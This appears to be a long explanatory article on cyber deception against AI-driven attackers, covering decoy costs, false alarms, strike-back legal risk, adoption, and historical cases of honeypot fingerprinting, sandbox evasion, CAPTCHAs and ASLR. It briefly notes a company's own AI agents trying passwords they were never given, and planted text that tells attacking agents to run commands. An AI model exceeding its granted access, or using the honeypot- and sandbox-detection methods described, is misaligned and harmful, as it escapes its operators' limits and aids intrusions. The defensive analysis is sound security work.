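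Now suppose 40 of those 50 cents pay for staff time, which doesn't get cheaper. A year later, the 64 decoys cost about $26, far more than the $10 break-in they are meant to prevent. This shows why defenders should worry more about the human work in a decoy than about its AI bill, although the example is invented and Epoch AI measured benchmark scores rather than honeypot tests. Attackers also have costs that won't fall, mainly the loss when an alarm gets them thrown out.

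### Upkeep, alarms and misdirected customers

Decoys need maintenance. When a company renames its servers or replaces its login system, somebody has to change the decoys to match, or they start to look out of place. Zeltser quotes a Forrester analyst who said in 2018 that companies saw deception as "just something else on their network that they have to deal with". A year later, a Gartner analyst advised buyers to check vendors' claims about how many hours of work it required.

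Even a little staff time costs more than the computing. If an employee who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes a month on a decoy, the labour costs $120 a year, which is 50 times what Roh and colleagues paid to plan the decoys for a whole application.

Investigating alarms also takes staff time, especially now that a company's own AI agents can set them off, as one of Ghifiardi's legitimate agents did. Thirty such alarms a month, at 20 minutes each, would take ten hours to investigate. Some of that time is useful, because an agent that tries a password it was never given may be exceeding its authority. Zeltser points out that decoys could help companies detect unsanctioned agents, or approved ones that exceed their limits. A company that wants decoys for this purpose should count some of these alarms as a benefit.

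Sending a real customer to a shadow copy could cost far more. The router that Roh and colleagues tested marked a harmless automated visitor as a suspect in two of 117 runs, both on an application whose broken links produced a burst of requests for missing files. It never diverted the visitor, but the true rate of diversion could still be as high as about 3%. Suppose the rate is much lower, at one customer in 1,000. A shop with 10,000 visitors a day would send ten of them to a copy where their orders vanish. If half of them meant to spend $50 each, the shop would lose $250 a day, or about 100 times the cost of planning its decoys.

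A customer diverted to the copy may think that the order went through, whereas a blocked customer sees an error and can complain. Roh and colleagues advise operators to keep a way to release people from the copy. A firm can avoid most of this risk by diverting only visitors who use a planted password or send an exploit for a flaw the firm has already fixed, but it then catches fewer attackers.

### Decoys that strike back

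A company may be breaking the law if it deploys decoys that attack the intruder. Mantis, for example, can open a connection that gives the defender control of the intruder's machine, and NebuSec's honeypots run code inside ARTEX's container.

In Britain, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised, even if the attempt fails. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer and carries a maximum sentence of ten years. The Act as passed contains no exception for people whose own systems are under attack.

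A booby-trapped file is meant to make somebody else's computer do something its owner hasn't agreed to, which is close to the wording of section 1. A defender could argue that the intruder's agent chose to download and run the file, but that doesn't change what the file was meant to do. American law is similar. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and Congress never passed the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have given some defenders a legal defence.

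Attackers also often work from hijacked machines, so the code may run on a computer belonging to another victim, such as a hospital or a small business. The defender usually can't find this out beforehand.

These offences are much less of a concern for a decoy that stays on its owner's system and only answers requests with false information. Planted text that tells an agent to run a command on its own machine carries a legal risk somewhere in between, because the defender never logs in to that machine but does intend the command to run there. For most companies, the legal risk of striking back will outweigh whatever they could learn from it.

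### Why few companies use deception

Deception has been available for decades but hasn't become standard. Zeltser, who calls himself a fan of it, thinks the main reason is that it has always been optional. He hasn't seen any major security framework, contract or insurance policy require it. Security teams with too much to do therefore start with the measures that somebody will check. Deception has been limited to cheap, low-effort decoys and to a few organisations with mature security programmes.

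A 2021 review named five leading deception vendors, and larger companies bought four of them in 2021 and 2022. Some of their features are now part of broader products for managing identities or protecting data, so more companies may have access to decoys than ever chose to buy them.

Zeltser sees good reasons for the renewed interest, because AI finds software flaws faster than companies can patch them, and a planted password can reveal an intruder who came in through an unpatched flaw. Investors seem to agree, and Tracebit raised $20 million in March 2026. But dealing with the newly found flaws also takes up the time staff would need to maintain decoys. Zeltser therefore doubts that deception will become mainstream this time either, and suggests adding decoys to projects that already have the team's attention, such as a new system for storing passwords.

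Better evidence might persuade more companies to use deception, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been trying to collect it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, asked organisations across the country to deploy deception so that the NCSC could find out where it works. Whitehouse said the two main uses were revealing unauthorised access, with simple tripwires and honeytokens, and gathering intelligence on attackers, with honeypots.

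The resulting pilot involved 121 British organisations and 14 suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. It included ten product trials in settings from cloud services to industrial equipment. ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy* reports that the agency found "a compelling case for increasing the use of cyber deception in the UK".

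But the NCSC also found that what deception achieves is hard to measure, and that the measures still need development. The trials therefore support using more deception, but they do not show how many break-ins it prevents or whether it is worth the money. Suppliers used terms so inconsistently that customers had trouble understanding what was on offer, and organisations lacked impartial guidance.

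A badly configured decoy can miss intruders, create "a false sense of security" or even give attackers a way in, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics as the key to combating hackers*. Decoys also need continuing work to stay effective, which put off earlier buyers.

Infosecurity Magazine adds that 90% of the participants keep their use of deception secret. That may be a mistake, because a credible announcement could raise an attacker's estimate of the share of decoys at almost no cost. In the $10 example, an attacker who believes that 10% of machines are decoys attacks without testing, but pays for a test each time if they believe the share is 30%. In the Tularosa study, the people who faced both decoys and a warning made the least progress. Companies that have no decoys would also benefit from the suspicion, at least until attackers learned which companies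 were bluffing.

### The case for a few honeytokens

Most of this expense and risk comes from elaborate decoys. A honeytoken such as a planted password needs no server, language model or copy of the application, and it can't send a customer to the wrong place. Its owner has to create it, put it where an intruder will look and make sure the alert reaches somebody. If setup takes an hour and testing the alert takes 15 minutes a month, the honeytoken requires four hours of work in its first year.

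It also works well in the signalling game, because the attacker can test it only by using it, and cheaper AI doesn't make using it any safer for the attacker.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommended decoys on similar grounds in September 2026, in its first guidance on the subject. The guidance presents decoys and honeytokens as a cheap way to detect and distract intruders (Starks, 2026, *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*). They are meant to help organisations catch intruders who use genuine passwords and the network's own tools, and who are hard to detect with ordinary monitoring (gHale, 2026, *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies*).

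Zorz (2026), in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys*, notes that CISA's advice on decoys is also meant for smaller teams. They have the least time for maintenance, so a few honeytokens suit them better than a fake network. But a firm with nobody to read alerts at night would also need an automatic response.

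## Earlier contests between disguise and detection in security

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out a principle for military codes that also explains why planted passwords can catch intruders who know that a company uses them. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) lists Kerckhoffs's six requirements, including that the enemy should be able to steal the system "without causing trouble" and that its users should be able to change the keys easily. Petitcolas draws the general lesson that any secret can fail, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

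This suggests that, as a rule of thumb, a decoy's disguise should last longer if it depends on a secret that the defender renews for each installation than if it works only while attackers don't know its design. The second kind should become less effective as attackers learn the design.

Almeshekah and Spafford (2014), in *Planning and Integrating Deception into Computer Security Defenses*, warn against reading Kerckhoffs's principle too strictly. Kerckhoffs was writing about codes, and hiding something still makes attackers work harder until they see through it, though it shouldn't be the main defence. They contrast two ways to deceive a visitor who asks for a network port (a numbered connection point) without permission. The system can hand out one port reserved for deception, but this stops working once visitors know the number. Or it can answer exactly as it would a legitimate request,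 then monitor and isolate whatever uses the port. Visitors who know about the second design still can't tell from the answer whether the system is monitoring them.

Four older contests in computer security show how well the rule holds up.

### Honeypots that one message can expose

For years, researchers and attackers found flaws in honeypots one at a time. Honeyd, a framework from 2004, altered its network traffic to fool scanning tools, but according to Bridges and colleagues, researchers quickly found other inconsistencies. In 2014, attackers recognised Kippo, an imitation remote-login server, by asking it to describe a particular system file. Developers could fix flaws like these as they learned of them.

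Vetterl and Clayton (2018), in *Bitter Harvest*, automated the search for differences between honeypots and the systems they imitate. They generated millions of slightly odd messages, sent them to real servers and to honeypots, measured how similar the replies were, and picked the message that best distinguished the two. For SSH, the standard protocol for remote logins, this took nearly 158 million probes of 14 programs or versions. They found that no honeypot behaved exactly like the system it imitated.

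One difference was in the padding that fills out an early message to the right length. The honeypots followed the SSH standard, which recommends random padding, but OpenSSH, the most common real server, had switched to zeros. An attacker could therefore identify a honeypot before trying a single password.

Vetterl and Clayton scanned the internet and found 7,605 honeypots of nine kinds. They had no independent list of honeypots to check their results against, but they estimated that one probe, at its best setting, missed 1.8% of SSH honeypots. The probes left no meaningful entries in the honeypots' logs, so an owner wouldn't know that an attacker had recognised the machine.

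Fixes reached honeypots slowly or not at all. *Bitter Harvest* (2018), a summary on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes many honeypots as "deployed and forgotten about". Of the SSH honeypots, 27% had not been updated in the previous 31 months. This figure matches the 758 machines still running Kippo, whose development had stopped in 2015. To get updates, their owners would have had to switch to another program. On 546 of these machines, a detection trick published in May 2014 still worked about 44 months later. Only 53% of the owners of Cowrie, Kippo's actively maintained successor, had installed improvements from seven months earlier.

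The developers were also slow to fix the flaws. Vetterl and Clayton told Cowrie's developer about the first ones in March 2017, and by June 2018 he had fixed only one. Much of the problem lay in the library Cowrie used to handle SSH, whose developers had never promised to match OpenSSH exactly. The developer of two other honeypots agreed that a proper fix would need a new architecture. The company behind a fourth honeypot took the flaws seriously, but pointed out that it had built the program to catch Mirai, malware that didn't check for honeypots.

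Mirai's creators had little reason to make it check for honeypots. In Vetterl and Clayton's second scan, about 20.6 million machines answered on the SSH port, and the researchers could identify 2,779 of these, or roughly one in 7,400, as honeypots. An attacker who will settle for any machine can ignore that risk. The risk is much higher for an attacker looking for industrial equipment. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a census of about 150,000 industrial systems on the internet, which estimated that around one in five were honeypots or otherwise anomalous.

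Vetterl and Clayton's long-term remedy was to put a modified copy of OpenSSH in front of Cowrie instead of imitating it, so that the honeypot would answer these probes as a real server does. But many owners kept using standard honeypots. *Gotta catch 'em all* (2021) reports a scan that combined several detection methods and identified 21,855 honeypots, again of nine kinds. Its methods differed from those of the earlier scan, so the higher count doesn't show that the number of honeypots had tripled. *A Review of Honeypots* (2026) analysed 64 papers and found that default settings were still the most common giveaway in honeypots that imitate industrial equipment. The latest step in this contest is Rouxii, the agent whose prompt explains such giveaways.

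*More Honeypot Fingerprinting Scans* (Ullrich, April 2026) describes an attacker who logged in to Cowrie honeypots with absurd passwords such as "definitely_not_valid_creds". Cowrie often accepts passwords at random, so a successful login revealed that the system was a honeypot. Ullrich, who helps run a large network of honeypots, wasn't sure this was worth fixing. Many of the network's honeypots are on home connections whose addresses change, so an attacker's list of them soon goes out of date. He also mainly wants to observe scans of the whole internet and doesn't expect to catch targeted attacks.

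### Malware that avoids analysts, and sometimes victims

In the second contest, the attacker's software looks for signs of the defender. Security analysts run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated and monitored computer, to see what they do. Malware authors responded with programs that check for a sandbox and behave harmlessly if they find one. Many sandboxes are virtual machines, computers simulated in software, and these leave traces such as the names of simulated devices. Analysts also use debuggers, tools for pausing and inspecting a running program, and any program can check through the operating system whether one is attached.

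In *Towards an Understanding of Anti-virtualization and Anti-debugging Behavior in Modern Malware*, Chen, Andersen and colleagues ran each of a set of malware samples from 2006 and 2007 on an ordinary computer, in a virtual machine and with a debugger attached. Of 6,222 usable samples, about 40% did less harm with the debugger attached than on the ordinary computer, and about 4% did less in the virtual machine.

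Analysts tried to hide their tools better. Some moved the monitoring outside the simulated computer, where malware has more trouble detecting it. Others went back to real hardware, which is slower and more expensive to use at scale. Still others intercepted the malware's checks and returned false answers. For *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021), Maffia, Nisi and colleagues built a tool that does this for 53 known techniques and used it on more than 180,000 files.

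In the yearly samples, the share of malware that used at least one evasion technique was 32% in 2016, 30% in 2018 and 40% in 2020. The true share may be higher, because the tool couldn't count undocumented techniques. But at least half of the evasive samples used only one technique, and malware authors often copy published ones, so a defender who covers the well-known techniques covers a lot of malware.

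Checks for virtual machines became less common over the same period. Maffia and colleagues think this is because companies now run most of their servers as virtual machines, so malware that avoided them would miss many of its best targets. If they are right, the check lost its value without any improvement in sandboxes, because a virtual machine was no longer a reliable sign of a sandbox.

Chen and colleagues had already tried to cause this deliberately. They added superficial signs of a virtual machine and a debugger to an ordinary Windows computer, including an empty window with the name of a popular debugger. Of 6,205 malware samples, 656 then did less harm, which is 11% of the total and 25% of those that had reacted to a real virtual machine or debugger. One variant of the Storm Worm, which was then widespread, no longer unpacked its malicious files, although it still changed a system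 setting. *Scarecrow* describes a later system that disguised users' computers in this way and deactivated 89.56% of the evasive samples in its test. That figure covers only malware known to run such checks, so it doesn't apply to attacks in general.

The most famous case, which may have been an accident, is WannaCry, a self-spreading program that encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. It hit organisations around the world on May 12, 2017. The program first tried to contact a long, meaningless, unregistered web address, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher who used the name MalwareTech, registered the address to track infections, which stopped new infections from encrypting files.

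MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) explains WannaCry's check for a nonexistent web address as a clumsy test for sandboxes. Some sandboxes answer requests for any address, so an answer from a nonexistent one suggests that an analyst is watching. Once the address existed, every infected machine that could reach it looked like a sandbox to the malware. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, doubts this explanation because WannaCry's creators must have known that somebody would quickly register the address, and because there are better ways to detect a sandbox. But he finds the main alternative, a deliberate off switch, no more convincing.

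Whatever the motive, using the same address in every copy was a mistake. MalwareTech contrasts it with the malware Necurs, which looks up five random addresses and shuts down only if they all lead to the same place. Nobody can register those addresses in advance because they are random. Kerckhoffs's rule applies to an attacker's checks as well as to a defender's disguises, because a defender who knows a fixed check can trigger it in every copy. The defender's advantage can be brief, though. *WannaCry New Variants Detected* (2017) reports that two new versions appeared within two days. One used a different address, which a researcher also registered. The other spread but could not encrypt anything because one of its files was damaged.

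Malware authors still check for sandboxes, but some take more care not to skip real victims by mistake. Joe Security, which sells sandboxes, describes a malicious program that looks for signs of a real graphics card and exits if it finds none. If the check fails or takes too long, the program treats the machine as real and continues.

### CAPTCHAs and a gap that closed

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to keep out automated visitors, originally a picture of distorted letters. Luis von Ahn and colleagues popularised the name in 2003. The "P" stands for "public" because they wanted designers to publish the program that generates the puzzles. As Kerckhoffs's rule recommends, the test would then depend only on the difficulty of the task and a fresh random puzzle each time.

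CAPTCHAs did not keep programs out for long. In 2003, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik presented a program that solved one simple type, then in use at Yahoo, 92% of the time. Designers responded by warping the letters more and crowding them together, which made the puzzles harder for people too. Spammers also got round the test without AI by paying people in low-wage countries to solve the puzzles, which by 2010 cost about a dollar per thousand.

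In 2014 Google reported that its own software could read the hardest distorted-text CAPTCHAs with 99.8% accuracy. The company then shifted towards judging visitors by their behaviour, and gave picture puzzles to those it wasn't sure about. In 2018 it introduced a version with no puzzle, which gives the website a score for how likely the visitor is to be human. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich used software to solve all the picture puzzles that Google's older version gave them. Websites still use CAPTCHAs, but mostly to make automated visits a little more expensive, or as one of many signals that a visitor may be automated.

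Randomising the puzzles didn't protect the test, because each picture had to contain the answer for people to solve it. The designers were relying on people being able to read pictures that machines couldn't, and new random puzzles couldn't restore that advantage once machines could read them too.

Several traps for AI attackers work only while models make a particular mistake. Unusual characters distinguished people from the four 2024 models because the models misread them, but the 2026 agents that Wang and colleagues tested recovered the intended text. Even if a defender generates a new trap of this kind for every visitor, one better model can defeat the whole method.

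### Hiding code at random addresses

Address-space layout randomisation (ASLR) protects programs that have certain flaws in how they handle memory. An attacker who exploits such a flaw often wants to make the program jump to a useful piece of its own code, which requires knowing that code's address. Computers once loaded a given program at much the same address every time, so an attacker could find the code's address on their own machine and use it on everyone else's. With ASLR, the operating system loads the code at a random address, usually chosen each time the program starts.

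The PaX project, which produced security additions for Linux, published a working version of address space layout randomisation in 2001. Major operating systems, including Windows from Vista onwards, adopted the idea over the next few years. The design is public, and attackers have studied it for more than 20 years.

Early versions of address space layout randomisation, which loads a program's code at a random position in memory, had too few possible positions to stop an attacker from trying them all. In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues attacked a web server on a 32-bit system, where the code could be in any of 65,536 positions. A wrong guess crashed one copy of the server, but the system replaced it with another that had the same layout, so the attacker could try the next position. The attack took 216 seconds on average.

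Choosing a new layout after each crash would only have doubled the attacker's average work. An attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average to find code that stays in one of 65,536 positions, and 65,536 guesses if the code moves after every guess. Adding positions helps far more. With 28 random bits instead of 16, there are about 268 million positions, and the same attack at the same speed would take more than ten days and crash the server some 134 million times, which most owners would notice.

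Attackers now usually look for a second flaw that reveals an address. The system tends to move a large block of code as a unit, so one leaked address can reveal the location of everything in the block until the program restarts. Attacks remain possible, but ASLR often forces the attacker to find two flaws instead of one. It has stayed in use because knowing the design doesn't remove that extra work.

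### Where Kerckhoffs's rule fits badly

The rule explains the first and last of these cases well. Standard honeypots became easy to find because their design is fixed, while ASLR has stayed in use because it relies on a fresh secret.

| Disguise or test | What changes each time | How an attacker gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard honeypot | Very little | Sends a message that a real server answers differently |
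| Analysis sandbox | Very little | Looks for known traces, at the risk of avoiding real machines |
| CAPTCHA | The puzzle | Reads the answer from the picture, or pays a person to |
| ASLR | The position of the code | Finds a leak, or guesses and risks a crash |

CAPTCHAs are a counterexample to the rule as stated, because they had a public design and a fresh secret and still failed. The attacker must also be unable to work out the secret from what the defender shows them. Cryptographers can take this condition for granted, because Kerckhoffs's first requirement was that the enemy should be unable to decipher the messages.

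Sandboxes fit badly for a different reason. Checks for virtual machines declined because ordinary servers became virtual, not because of any secret. A disguise can last without a secret if the attacker can see no difference between the fake and the real thing. Vetterl and Clayton's remedy of running real OpenSSH code in the honeypot works the same way.

The rule also doesn't predict how quickly a known disguise becomes less effective. Publishing a way to detect a disguise matters only once attackers have a reason to use it. Honeypots with published flaws kept catching Mirai because its developers didn't check for them, and Ullrich's honeypots are still useful although some attackers recognise them.

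A planted password that looks exactly like a real one meets the amended rule, but it is a very weak secret by the standards of ASLR. An attacker who picks one of ten passwords, one of them planted, avoids the trap 90% of the time, while an attacker who guesses once among 65,536 memory positions succeeds 0.0015% of the time. The alarm that goes off when someone uses the planted password makes up for this weakness.

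A planted password also can't share a recognisable feature with other planted passwords. SSH servers are supposed to have unique identifying keys, but in their first scan Vetterl and Clayton found 1,006 honeypots that shared 71 keys, probably because their owners had copied the same files to every machine. An attacker who recognised one honeypot could recognise the others with the same key. Similarly, if a supplier created every customer's planted cloud keys in the same few accounts, attackers could recognise them all from any part of a key that identified the account.

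### What changes with AI attackers

Attackers have always shared their checks for decoys, and AI attackers can share them faster. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) modelled when secrecy helps a defender. In the model, this depends on whether an attack is the first of its kind or a repeat, what attackers learn from each attempt, and whether they tell one another. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of Swire's later work, adds the defence's uniqueness as a factor. It classes firewalls and mass-market software as low in uniqueness, and a popular honeypot belongs in the same group. AI agents weaken the case for relying on a secret design on all these counts. One operator can run thousands of attacks, record what gave each decoy away and add it to the prompt of every later agent.

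The slow updates of 2018 would then be much more harmful. If a supplier changes its decoys every 30 days and attackers need seven days to find a reliable check for the new version, the disguise is intact for 23% of the time. If AI cuts the search to one day, the supplier has to release a new version about every four days to keep that 23%. Suppliers that run decoys as an online service could manage this because they can update every customer at once, but somebody who installed an open-source honeypot and forgot about it could not. ASLR avoids this problem because the operating system chooses new positions automatically.

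Defenders hope to get the same benefit by having AI generate fresh decoys. This would help against attackers who check for lists of default files and greetings. But Vetterl and Clayton would still have found the 7,605 honeypots even if each had its own convincing set of files, because the telltale differences were in the underlying software they shared. Generated decoys need to vary at whatever level the attacker checks, or use the real software at that level.

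Decoys that differ in every visible detail may still have something in common if the same model wrote them. CAPTCHAs are the closest precedent. Every puzzle was new, but the published program could produce unlimited puzzles with answers, which were ideal for training a machine to solve new ones. Similarly, an attacker with a copy of a decoy generator could produce thousands of fake servers, mix them with real ones and train an agent to tell them apart. With ASLR, by contrast, an attacker can practise on a million copies and learn nothing about where the code will be on the next machine. A new decoy from a known generator is as safe as a new memory layout only if nothing in the decoy shows that it came from the generator.

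Defenders can train too, as Wang and colleagues did, and they have an advantage over the designers of CAPTCHAs. A CAPTCHA has to contain its own answer because every legitimate visitor must be able to solve it. A decoy has no legitimate users, so nothing in it needs to reveal that it is fake.

The lesson from sandboxes, that an overcautious attacker loses real targets, applies only partly to network intruders. Chen and colleagues argued that for malware, running in front of an analyst is far worse than skipping a real victim. That holds for a program that spreads to any machine it can reach. An intruder in a company's network may need one particular server, and will tolerate more suspicious signs to get it. The chance of meeting a decoy also differs greatly. An attacker scanning the internet in 2018 could ignore one SSH honeypot in 7,400, but an intruder on a company network where a fifth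 of the machines are decoys has good reason to check.

AI agents are also less rigid than WannaCry, which shut down after a single unexpected answer. An agent that got the same answer could look up a few random addresses and, if none of them answered, infer that somebody had registered the first one. Disguises that trigger a fixed check will therefore probably work best against agents whose harness makes the decision in ordinary code, before the model can review it.
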